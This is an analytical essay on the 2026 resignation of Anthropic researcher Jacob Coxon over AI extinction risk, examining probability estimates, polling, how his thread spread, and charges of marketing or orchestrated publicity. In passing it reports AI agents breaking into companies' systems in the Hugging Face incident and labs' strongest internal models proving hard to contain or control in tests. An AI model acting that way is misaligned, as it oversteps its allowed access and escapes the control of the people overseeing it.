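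People can still reason about such a number by breaking it into steps. For extinction through loss of control, one simple version is:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence arrives in the period) × P(people lose control of it, if it arrives) × P(everyone dies, if they lose control)

If one researcher puts these at 50%, 40% and 50%, the result is 10%. Another who chooses 90%, 15% and 75% also gets about 10%. The second researcher is much surer that superintelligence is coming, but also much more confident that people could control it. The two would probably disagree about whether to spend money on slowing AI or on alignment research, even though their results match.

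Small disagreements about each step also multiply, so a third researcher who halves each of the first one's figures gets 1.25%, an eighth of the original result. This partly explains how well-informed people can differ so widely. Hubinger's post gave only the final figure, so readers cannot tell which step worries him most. Christiano's warning concerned the second and third steps. He said what he expected if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, but not how likely they are to do so.

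An estimate this vague may still justify action. Axios points out that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but that almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Even if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, a 1% chance would be an extraordinary risk for a company to impose on everyone.

### Ten years or the end of the decade?

Coxon wrote of danger "by the end of the decade", while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years from September 2026. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* noted the difference.

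If the yearly risk *r* is constant, a 10% risk over ten years means that the chance of surviving all ten is 90%:

(1 − *r*)^10 = 0.9

*r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

About 4.3 years separated Hubinger's post from the end of 2030. Over that time, the risk would be:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

If the decade ends with 2029, the figure falls to about 3.4%. So "more than 10% within the next decade" does not by itself imply a 10% risk by Coxon's date. Someone who expected a 10% risk by the end of 2030, and a constant rate after that, would put the ten-year risk at about 22%.

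A constant rate is only an illustration and probably doesn't match what Hubinger believes. He thinks current models pose little risk and fears what self-improving ones might do. If the yearly risk started very low and doubled every year to reach a total of 10% over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 0.2%. But if he expects superintelligence within two or three years and thinks the danger is greatest just after it arrives, most of the 10% could fall before 2031. His estimate is compatible with Coxon's deadline, but supports it only with a further assumption about when the dangerous systems will appear.

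### Other estimates

Hubinger's figure was not unusual among prominent people in AI, but the figures journalists compare it with often refer to different outcomes and time periods.

| Who | Date | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% | The Next Web |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | 25% | Axios |
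| Elon Musk | Not given | AI catastrophe | Not given | Up to 20% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 2023 (history) | Extinction or, in Lichtenberg's account, catastrophe | Not given | 10–20% | Axios; Lichtenberg |
| Typical respondent, AI Impacts survey | 2022 (history) | Extinction or similarly severe outcomes | None | 5% | Nolan |

Amodei's 25% includes outcomes that go very badly without anyone dying, so it isn't necessarily more alarming than Hubinger's 10%. If Hinton was thinking of several decades, his range would mean a much lower yearly risk than Hubinger's. At a constant rate, 10% over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, a third of Hubinger's yearly risk.

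AI Impacts, a research group, has run surveys that include researchers who are neither famous nor employed by the labs. In 2022 it contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, a response rate of 17%. It asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. When it asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%.

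That increase is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The wording may have made the danger more vivid, which suggests that researchers' answers to such questions are not very stable. The low response rate is another reason for caution, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

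The 10% result is close to Hubinger's figure, as Nolan says, but the survey question had no deadline and included outcomes that people could survive. AI Impacts' larger 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%, included a version of the question that asked about the next 100 years, and the median answer was again 5%. At a constant rate, that is about 0.5% over ten years, roughly a twentieth of Hubinger's estimate. Both surveys took place before AI agents could do long projects or break into companies, so respondents might well answer differently today.

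### Who joins a safety team?

Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety. People who already fear AI are more likely to apply for such jobs, so a safety team's views may not represent those of the whole company.

Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 technical staff think the risk of extinction is at least 10%. If 20% of these worried staff join the safety team, but only 2.5% of the others do, the team will have 40 worried members and 20 who are less worried. Two-thirds of the team will then be worried, compared with a fifth of the technical staff. If the worried members are also more likely to post about a colleague's resignation, the public replies will be even less representative of the staff.

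The three are not independent sources either. In his 2025 essay, Hubinger thanked both Marks and Benton for discussions, comments or feedback. Close colleagues may agree because they have seen the same evidence or because they have spent years persuading one another. Similarly, Marks's observation that senior staff worry more may reflect their greater knowledge of unreleased models, or a tendency by the company to promote and keep people who share its founders' concerns.

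Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works at neither company, thinks their culture distorts judgement. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he describes a "religious energy" among staff, especially at Anthropic. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure seriously. He accepts that a substantial group of lab employees shares Coxon's views, but doubts whether they are a majority. He concedes that many of these researchers bet on AI early and have been right about its capabilities "again and again".

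Selection can also work in the other direction. Some of the people who fear AI most refuse to work on it or, like Coxon, leave. Those who stay may have shares whose value depends on the company's growth. Others may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. Korbak and colleagues, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that the handling of their case had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Employees who consider the danger remote also had little to gain by arguing with a frightened public in the week of the thread.

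An anonymous survey asking all technical staff how likely a specific outcome is by a specific date would be much better evidence than any number of posts on X. Until someone conducts one, the replies show that the fear is sincere and reaches senior levels at both companies, but not that most employees put the risk as high as Hubinger does.

### The fears employees reported in November

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found the stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests.

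In September, Hubinger had called the risk from existing models low and worried about future ones, but the November report was about models the companies had already built. It also described concern among "many" employees, not just a few named safety researchers, although "many" does not indicate what proportion. The report does not show that belief in a high risk of extinction had spread, because an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may be worried about hacking or other misuse.

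Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports that point, because its first signs came from research models that OpenAI never intended to release.

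## Why did this resignation spread when earlier ones did not?

Researchers more senior than Coxon had been leaving AI companies over safety since 2023, but their warnings reached far fewer people than his did. His case stood out because colleagues still employed at Anthropic backed him within hours, and because he spoke at the end of a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Press coverage, organised sharing and X's ranking system probably helped too. These factors coincided, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

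### How far the thread travelled

Coxon posted at 00:04 UTC on 9 September. Less than two days later, Lichtenberg reported more than 100 million views. On 12 September, *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) showed 167 million views, 783,000 likes, 162,000 reposts and 19,600 replies. The next day, paddo counted 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. By late September the total was about 173 million views, so nearly all of them came in the first four days.

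Views greatly overstate how many people read a post. X counts a view whenever it shows the post to a logged-in user, even if they scroll straight past, and it can count the same person more than once. If each person saw the post four times on average, 169 million views would mean about 42 million people.

The view count also covers only the first post. The extinction claim came in the third, and the count doesn't show how many people read that far. The first post received one like for every 214 views and one repost for about every 1,030.

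### Earlier warnings

| Who left | Company and date | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks | Google, May 2023 | Human-level AI might be much closer than he had thought | No comparable figure |
| Jan Leike, co-leader of a team working on aligning superintelligence | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, safeguards researcher | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
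| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher | Anthropic, September 2026 | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | 169 million by 13 September |

Coxon's first post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. The gap with Sharma's is wider, although Sharma's figure covers only two days. Hinton announced his departure in an interview with the New York Times, so his reach cannot be compared by post views. Lichtenberg notes that Hinton's warning remained a reference point for years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, also left in May 2024 after disputes over safety.

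Seniority doesn't explain the difference, since Coxon was less senior than any of these people. His wording may explain some of it. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but its best-known line is about a company's priorities, while Coxon told readers that their own lives were at risk. However, Sharma's warning was just as stark, and it spread the least.

### The preference cascade

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the response a "preference cascade", and paddo adopted the term. In a preference cascade, people who had hidden a view quickly start to voice it because others have begun to.

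The idea comes largely from the economist Timur Kuran, who studied how people misrepresent what they want or believe when being honest would hurt them. He called this preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used it to explain why the fall of communism in eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many citizens opposed their governments but hid it, so each underestimated how many others felt the same. Once some protested openly, it became safer for others to join them.

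Something similar could happen inside a company. An employee who publicly repeats the fears Coxon heard in private risks their career, or at least awkwardness at work, but the risk shrinks as more colleagues speak out.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how such a process can depend on one person. He gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a riot with 100 people, but the model applies just as well to ten employees deciding whether to speak.

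Suppose ten employees each have a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The employee with threshold 0 speaks first. That is enough for the employee with threshold 1, and the two of them are enough for the employee with threshold 2. The process continues until all ten have spoken.

If just the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first employee would still speak. But nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to speak.

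In general, let *F*(*n*) be the number of people whose threshold is *n* or lower. If *n* people have spoken, *F*(*n*) people are willing to, and the process stops when the two are equal:

- In the first group, *F*(0) = 1, *F*(1) = 2, *F*(2) = 3 and so on, up to *F*(9) = 10. It stops at ten.
- In the second group, *F*(0) = 1 and *F*(1) = 1. It stops at one.

The average thresholds in the two groups are 4.5 and 4.6, so their members are almost equally willing to speak, yet an observer would see everyone speak out in one group and only one person in the other. So if few of Leike's colleagues backed him publicly in 2024, that is weak evidence that they disagreed with him. Similarly, the support for Coxon does not prove that many people at the labs had changed their minds since then.

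### Does the order of events fit?

Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post on X, Joe Benton after about three and a half hours and Samuel Marks after a little over six. These times come from the post numbers in the links in Lichtenberg's article, since X encodes the time of posting in each number. Four days later, Amodei said that he mostly agreed with Coxon. According to paddo, two members of OpenAI's safety staff also wrote, in a personal capacity, that the labs should slow down.

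A cascade would produce that sequence, but so would several colleagues seeing the same thread one evening and answering when they got round to it. The models differ on what Benton and Marks would have done if Hubinger had stayed silent, which nobody can observe.

Much of what these people believed was already public, which is a bigger problem for paddo's argument that private belief became public because "enough people with badges confirmed it at once". Hubinger published his worries about future models in 2025. Amodei gave his 25% estimate the same year, and he and Pachocki both signed the July letter. Pachocki's essay also came out before the thread, so he cannot have been waiting for Coxon to go first.

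They did speak more bluntly. People who signed the July letter did so alongside a thousand others, but Hubinger gave a numerical estimate of extinction risk on his own, in support of someone who had just accused Hubinger's employer of recklessness. If there was a cascade, it was of people speaking more plainly, and it had probably begun by July.

The cascade also involves a few dozen people at most. It may explain why those employees spoke up, but it doesn't by itself explain why millions of people who had never heard of them paid attention.

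### What else could have made it spread?

paddo thinks the colleagues' agreement is also what carried the thread to the public. On this account, earlier resignations met "silence from the building", so outsiders could dismiss each one as a single person's opinion. When the head of alignment science says that the person who quit is correct, the claim is much harder to wave away. News coverage gives this some support. The Next Web published its article at 07:33 UTC on 9 September, seven and a half hours after the thread, and already treated Hubinger's reply as half the story. Many people who learned of the resignation from the news therefore heard the accusation and the endorsement together.

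But colleagues may have replied because the thread was already spreading and friends or journalists were asking them about it. Hourly view counts would help settle this. If views rose sharply in the first 83 minutes, Hubinger could have added to the spread but not started it.

Another possible explanation is the summer's incidents. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, quotes her Fortune colleague Emily Forlini, who thought the Hugging Face attack had given people a tangible example of AI going rogue. Forlini also suggested that worries about jobs and energy-hungry data centres had made the public more willing to listen. The timing fits, because Leike, Hinton and Sharma all spoke before the attack. Lichtenberg similarly thinks the "Overton window", the range of ideas people consider acceptable to discuss at a given time, had opened wider than ever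 to talk of an AI apocalypse.

Yet the incidents alone do not explain why the resignation spread. The July letter also followed them, with far more signatories and several famous names, and Lichtenberg counts it among the warnings that came before Coxon's breakthrough. The public did not learn the full scale of the Hugging Face attack until late August, which may explain some of the difference. A young man giving up his job and shares is also a much more interesting story than a letter about a mechanism for pacing.

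Coxon also received a lot of press coverage. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him just before he posted, and he gave several interviews that same day. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. This coverage helps explain how the story reached people outside the technology world, but the New York Times covered Hinton's resignation in 2023, and that story did not spread in the same way. Journalists also choose stories that are already drawing attention, so part of the coverage was a result of the spread.

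Organised promotion has the same limitation. Geudens notes that Coxon asked a group chat of about ten people to share his post. Ten well-connected people can get a post noticed in its first hour, but it can reach 164,000 reposts only if many strangers also want to share it.

X's ranking system may have mattered more than any of the people involved. Its main feed selects posts for each user partly by predicting which ones that user will respond to. A post that attracts replies and reposts early is shown to more people, and when some of them respond, it is shown to still more. This may have happened on an unusual scale with Coxon's post. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts and a million views, or 200 views per repost, while Coxon's had more than 1,000 views per repost. Either the feed showed Coxon's post to many more people who did not follow anyone sharing it, or accounts with very large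 followings reposted it. The public figures are not enough to tell which.

Luck also played a part. In a 2006 experiment, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They put some participants in eight separate groups, where each person could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the same song could be a hit in one group and fail in another, because early downloads attracted later ones. Coxon's thread presumably had the qualities of a possible hit, but if the same week happened again, the thread might reach 20 million views instead of 170 million.

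Of these explanations, the colleagues' endorsement and the summer's incidents best fit the comparison with earlier resignations, because neither was present to the same degree when Leike and Sharma resigned. The other factors amplify whatever people are already inclined to share. The comparison rests on one resignation that spread very widely and three or four that spread less, so it can't support a much stronger conclusion.

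### Did the public become more afraid?

Many Americans said they were concerned about AI extinction well before Coxon resigned. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). The June poll had a margin of error of about four points, so even the rise from March to June is only just larger than chance could produce.

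Other pollsters asked how likely the outcome was. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News survey by YouGov from October 2025, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll that The Argument, an American magazine, ran in early summer 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from the week after the thread. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives that poll's dates and a fuller breakdown. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month.

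| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned are you that it will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat |
| YouGov | November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | Same | 43% |
| YouGov | June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | Same | 43% |
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is it to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat |
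| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is human extinction because of it likely? | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 US adults | What is the chance that it could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future systems could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |

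The table's rows for June (27%) and September (63%) don't establish a surge in concern, because the first figure counts people who thought extinction likely and the second includes those who saw a "moderate" chance that AI could cause it. A person who put the risk at 15% might reasonably be counted in the second figure but not the first. The 53% and the 27% both date from before the resignation, and their 26-point difference is probably due more to wording and sampling than to Americans becoming less worried over the winter.

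"Concerned" is also ambiguous, because some respondents may use it to say how likely they think extinction is and others to say how much they would mind it.

None of the pollsters asked similar samples the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after 8 September, so these polls are not a fair test of the thread's effect on that fear. Quinnipiac repeated a broader question from its March poll. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. This suggests that opinion did not turn against AI in general, but people could have become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their view of AI's effect on their daily lives.

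The clearest change over a longer period is a growing gap between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If warnings from the labs were the main cause, conservatives would probably have become more worried too. Three years of arguments about jobs, data centres and the government's closeness to technology companies could have affected liberals more than anything Coxon wrote. The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

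In the September polls, support for pausing AI development depended a good deal on whether the pollster offered a milder option. Politico found 48% in favour of pausing the development of more advanced systems and 31% in favour of continuing. When Quinnipiac offered more choices, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

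Only 26% of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, but 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More of Quinnipiac's respondents worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), which was Coxon's main fear.

### Did the attention last?

View counts show that interest in the thread faded quickly, but interest in the subject continued. On 2 November, the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movement concerned with extinction risk, complained in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) that major outlets were still giving space to Coxon and others who share his fears. Torres chose the examples to support this complaint, so they show that such coverage existed but not how common it was. Three weeks later, the psychologist Steven Pinker published *Will We All Go Together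 When We Go?* (2026), a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom. The next day, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' strongest models.

Editors' interest in the question is a poor guide to how much it matters to the public. In The Argument's June poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it. The episode may have raised its priority since then. SmarterArticles was still discussing this gap in October, noting that many people read Hubinger's estimate and then asked a chatbot to draft an email, perhaps within the hour. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half the public used AI every week that autumn, and that their concerns were mostly about privacy and trust.

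## Was the warning a marketing stunt or an organised campaign?

Coxon planned at least some of the publicity for his resignation, and he may have had help from a firm that works for AI safety advocates. The claim that he was advertising AI is much weaker, because he left Anthropic before he owned any shares in it and attacked the company while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some critics also suspect that AI companies welcome such warnings because they want rules that would shut out rivals. Anthropic has tried to influence legislation, but the proposals it is known to have backed do not fit that suspicion well.

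### Does talk of extinction sell AI?

Coxon wrote in his third post that developers' fear of AI was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product. He argues that AI companies spend enormous sums on a technology whose profits are still speculative, so they need investors and customers to believe that it is extraordinarily powerful. In his view, nothing makes it sound more powerful than the claim that it could end civilisation, which also implies that it can handle everyday tasks such as office email. He concludes that warnings from Coxon, Amodei and others are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

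The journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic predictions a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to steer regulation, and says they terrorise the public. After she shared a sceptical post about Coxon, readers wrote to ask what a company could gain by saying its industry was working towards human extinction, which she thought was a fair question.

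The answer depends on whom the companies are trying to persuade. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Recent commercials have shown AI organising a book club or helping with a eulogy. AI companies advertise convenience to customers, which suggests that they don't expect fear to sell subscriptions.

Investors are a more plausible audience, since some will pay a lot for a small chance of owning part of a technology that changes everything. Serazio points out that Elon Musk and many others called for a pause in 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. But this shows only that the warnings did not frighten investors away. Sales of AI products grew quickly over the same years, which would have attracted money anyway. Investors evidently do not need to hear about extinction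 to believe in AI, since Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, became the world's most valuable company while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was publicly dismissing talk of doom.

Warnings also carry financial risks for the companies. Within a day of Coxon's thread, Senator Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and a pause would lower the value of any company whose investors are paying for future models. American securities law gave Anthropic another reason for caution, because it limits how a company may stir up demand for its shares before a public sale, and a company that breaks the rules may have to delay the sale.

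None of this rules out the effect that Serazio describes. Some investors may well have read the thread and concluded that AI was even more valuable than they had thought. But because this effect can occur "intentional or not", it is no evidence of why Coxon spoke. What he stood to gain or lose is a better guide to his motive.

### The shares Coxon gave up

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. An employee who leaves keeps the vested shares and normally loses the rest. Many technology companies spread a grant over four years, and no shares vest during an initial period called a cliff, so someone who leaves before it ends gets nothing from the grant.

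Coxon told Axios that Anthropic employees' shares start to vest after six months and that he had left after four. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Almost everything known about his shares comes from that interview.

| Fact | Source | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Shares at Anthropic start to vest after six months | Coxon, to Axios | Any colleague could contradict it, so a false statement would be risky |
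| He left two months before that point | Coxon, to Axios | Other reports give him a shorter stay, which would put vesting further off |
| The first shares would have vested in early November | Calculated from his dates | As reliable as the dates |
| None of his Anthropic shares had vested | Coxon, to Axios | Follows from the six-month rule on either account of his dates |
| He still holds shares in OpenAI | Axios, after the interview | Axios gave neither their number nor their value |
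| The value of what he gave up | Axios gave no figure | Unknown |

An invented example shows what leaving early might have cost. Suppose Anthropic had granted Coxon shares worth $2 million, vesting evenly over four years. Six months is an eighth of that time, so the first instalment would have been:

$2,000,000 × 6/48 = $250,000

By resigning in September instead of November, he would have given up $250,000 that he could have secured with two more months' work. He would also have lost the other $1.75 million, but earning all of it would have taken another three and a half years. The first instalment is therefore the better measure of what he sacrificed by leaving when he did. If the share price had doubled by the time he could sell, the loss would have doubled too.

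Whatever the true figure, someone who wanted to profit from Anthropic's share sale had an obvious reason to wait until November. Axios contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, by which time their shares had presumably vested.

However, Coxon kept his OpenAI shares. He worked there for about three years, so they could easily be worth more than the shares he gave up, and OpenAI was preparing a public sale. If fear raises the value of every leading AI company, as Serazio's argument implies, Coxon could still gain from spreading it. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives too, and suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would probably cut the value of his remaining shares. Most of what he has asked for runs against his financial interest in AI.

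### Do the companies want rules that shut out rivals?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules or the regulator. In October 2025, nearly a year before Coxon resigned, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering".

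Coxon could sincerely fear extinction and still be useful to a company that wants protection from competitors. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how "bootleggers and Baptists" could support the same law for different reasons. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day.

Safety rules can protect large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, but a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 20%. Good evidence of capture would therefore include:

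- proposals from the leading companies that load the same fixed costs onto small developers;
- a licensing system that existing companies could pass easily and newcomers could not;
- internal messages that discuss safety rules as a way to hold back competitors.

In September 2025, however, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which include Anthropic and OpenAI but not most start-ups.

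Anthropic's later draft of a federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, gives critics more evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the proposed federal Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The draft suggests that Anthropic wanted a single set of rules it could accept. But overriding state laws would also free its competitors from them, so it is a poor way to keep competitors out. Similarly, when Alex Bores accused OpenAI of working against compulsory outside audits, he was complaining that the company wanted less regulation, not more.

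A pause on development could help the leaders more directly, depending on how legislators wrote it. If each company had to stop at its present level, the leaders would keep their lead during the pause. If the law instead capped all companies at the level of the best existing models, smaller developers could catch up. Coxon did not say which he meant. Which version the companies preferred would be useful evidence about their motives.

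### The money behind AI safety groups

A broader version of the capture charge concerns the organisations that would check the companies' work. In a post on X, Bass (2026) wrote that Anthropic had built a "regulatory capture machine" and named Coxon as a product of it. He points to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Bass says the foundation's Anthropic shares rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He says this money supports METR, which Amodei wants to use as an outside evaluator, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. He argues that as Anthropic grows, there is more money for people who warn about AI and for people who would regulate it.

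Bass says his figures come from his own audit, and they need checking against the foundation's accounts. But the general link between AI wealth and safety funding is real. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker closely tied to Good Ventures. She also describes another possible $40 billion a year in funding that depends on two AI companies' share sales. An evaluator whose future grants depend on Anthropic's share price has a conflict of interest, even if Anthropic never pays it.

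Bass's claim that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll" does not follow. The grants come from a donor who owns shares in Anthropic, and Bass does not show that the company decides who receives them. An organisation that needed Anthropic's shares to rise would have reason to go easy on the company, which is a good argument for finding evaluators with other sources of money. But that incentive is a poor explanation for Coxon's public accusation that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

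### Who organised the publicity?

The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive on Coxon's resignation shortly before he posted his thread. The article quoted him, so he must have spoken to the newspaper before he told the public. He also asked a group chat to share the thread. Together, these facts suggest that he planned the announcement.

Planning of this kind is normal, because a person about to accuse two powerful companies has good reason to want an accurate account in a major newspaper on the same day. Critics wanted to know whether an organisation had planned it with Coxon. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked him about working with third parties, Coxon answered, "Not at all."

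On 24 September, the technology publication Pirate Wires challenged that answer. Its article *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety advocates among its clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source, whom Pirate Wires describes as having direct knowledge, made the more serious allegation that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a leading advocate of halting the race to superintelligence, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

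Coxon was 27, had no press office and suddenly had requests from around the world after the thread, so a firm could have started booking his interviews only then. The Soares bookings, however, if they happened as described, mean that somebody at DEY. knew about the resignation beforehand and prepared to use it. They would not show that the firm or its clients persuaded him to resign or wrote what he said.

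Whether Coxon's answer on Fox was false depends on when DEY. began helping him and how he understood the question. If the firm was already arranging his interviews when he spoke to Baier, most viewers would reasonably feel misled. He might have understood "third parties" to mean funders or campaign groups, but a firm that represents such groups is close enough that he should have mentioned it. If the firm began helping him only later, the answer could have been true when he gave it. In its post announcing the story, Pirate Wires did not say when the work began or who paid for it. A contract, an invoice or a dated email about the Soares bookings would settle both points.

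For now, the report makes some professional involvement likely, but the claim of advance coordination rests on one anonymous source. The denial on Fox probably matters more to Coxon's reputation than any professional help, because people can more easily forgive a whistleblower for hiring help than for concealing it.

Critics also accused Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, of taking part in an orchestrated campaign. In 2021, she gave internal company documents to the Wall Street Journal, which published a series of articles before she revealed her identity on television. She had lawyers and a public relations firm. The campaign was organised, but the documents were genuine, and readers could judge Facebook by them without trusting her. Coxon released no documents, so readers have to rely more on his word. A misleading answer about who helped him would therefore damage his credibility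 more than it would have damaged hers.

### Coxon's links to effective altruism

Another critic, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative American group that investigates the funding of charities, alleged that Coxon had received money from the effective altruism movement before he worked in AI. The movement's aim is to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and some of its members and largest donors consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

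The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, sets out the allegations:

- In 2021, Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a self-described "college of political technology" in London. It had reportedly received grants from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022, he received $20,159 from a Good Ventures scholarship programme for people interested in the long-term future, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings.

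Goertzel writes that the scholarship programme existed and spent millions of dollars, but he calls the exact sum "online gossip" because records naming individual recipients no longer seem to be public. The figure is so precise that it probably came from a document, but the group may have misread it. The Newspeak House link is weaker evidence of funding, since a grant to an institution does not mean that each of its fellows received one.

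Even if every detail is right, a scholarship in 2022 was not payment for a thread in 2026. It is better evidence that Coxon was interested in these ideas before OpenAI hired him. On the invented figures above, the shares he gave up by leaving two months early would have been worth about twelve times as much as the scholarship.

Building on this, Goertzel points out that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, has long encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and influence them from inside. In his account, Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who entered the industry with an agenda and chose his moment to go public. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He adds that Coxon told TIME he hoped to do work like that of Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts for the public.

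Some of this is plausible. Coxon took a scholarship for work on the long-term future, so he had probably thought about AI risk. But his career fits other explanations at least as well. A gifted mathematician does not need an ideological reason to accept a well-paid job at OpenAI, and it would be odd for someone campaigning to slow AI development to spend three years making models stronger. Goertzel himself accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt and that he is technically very able.

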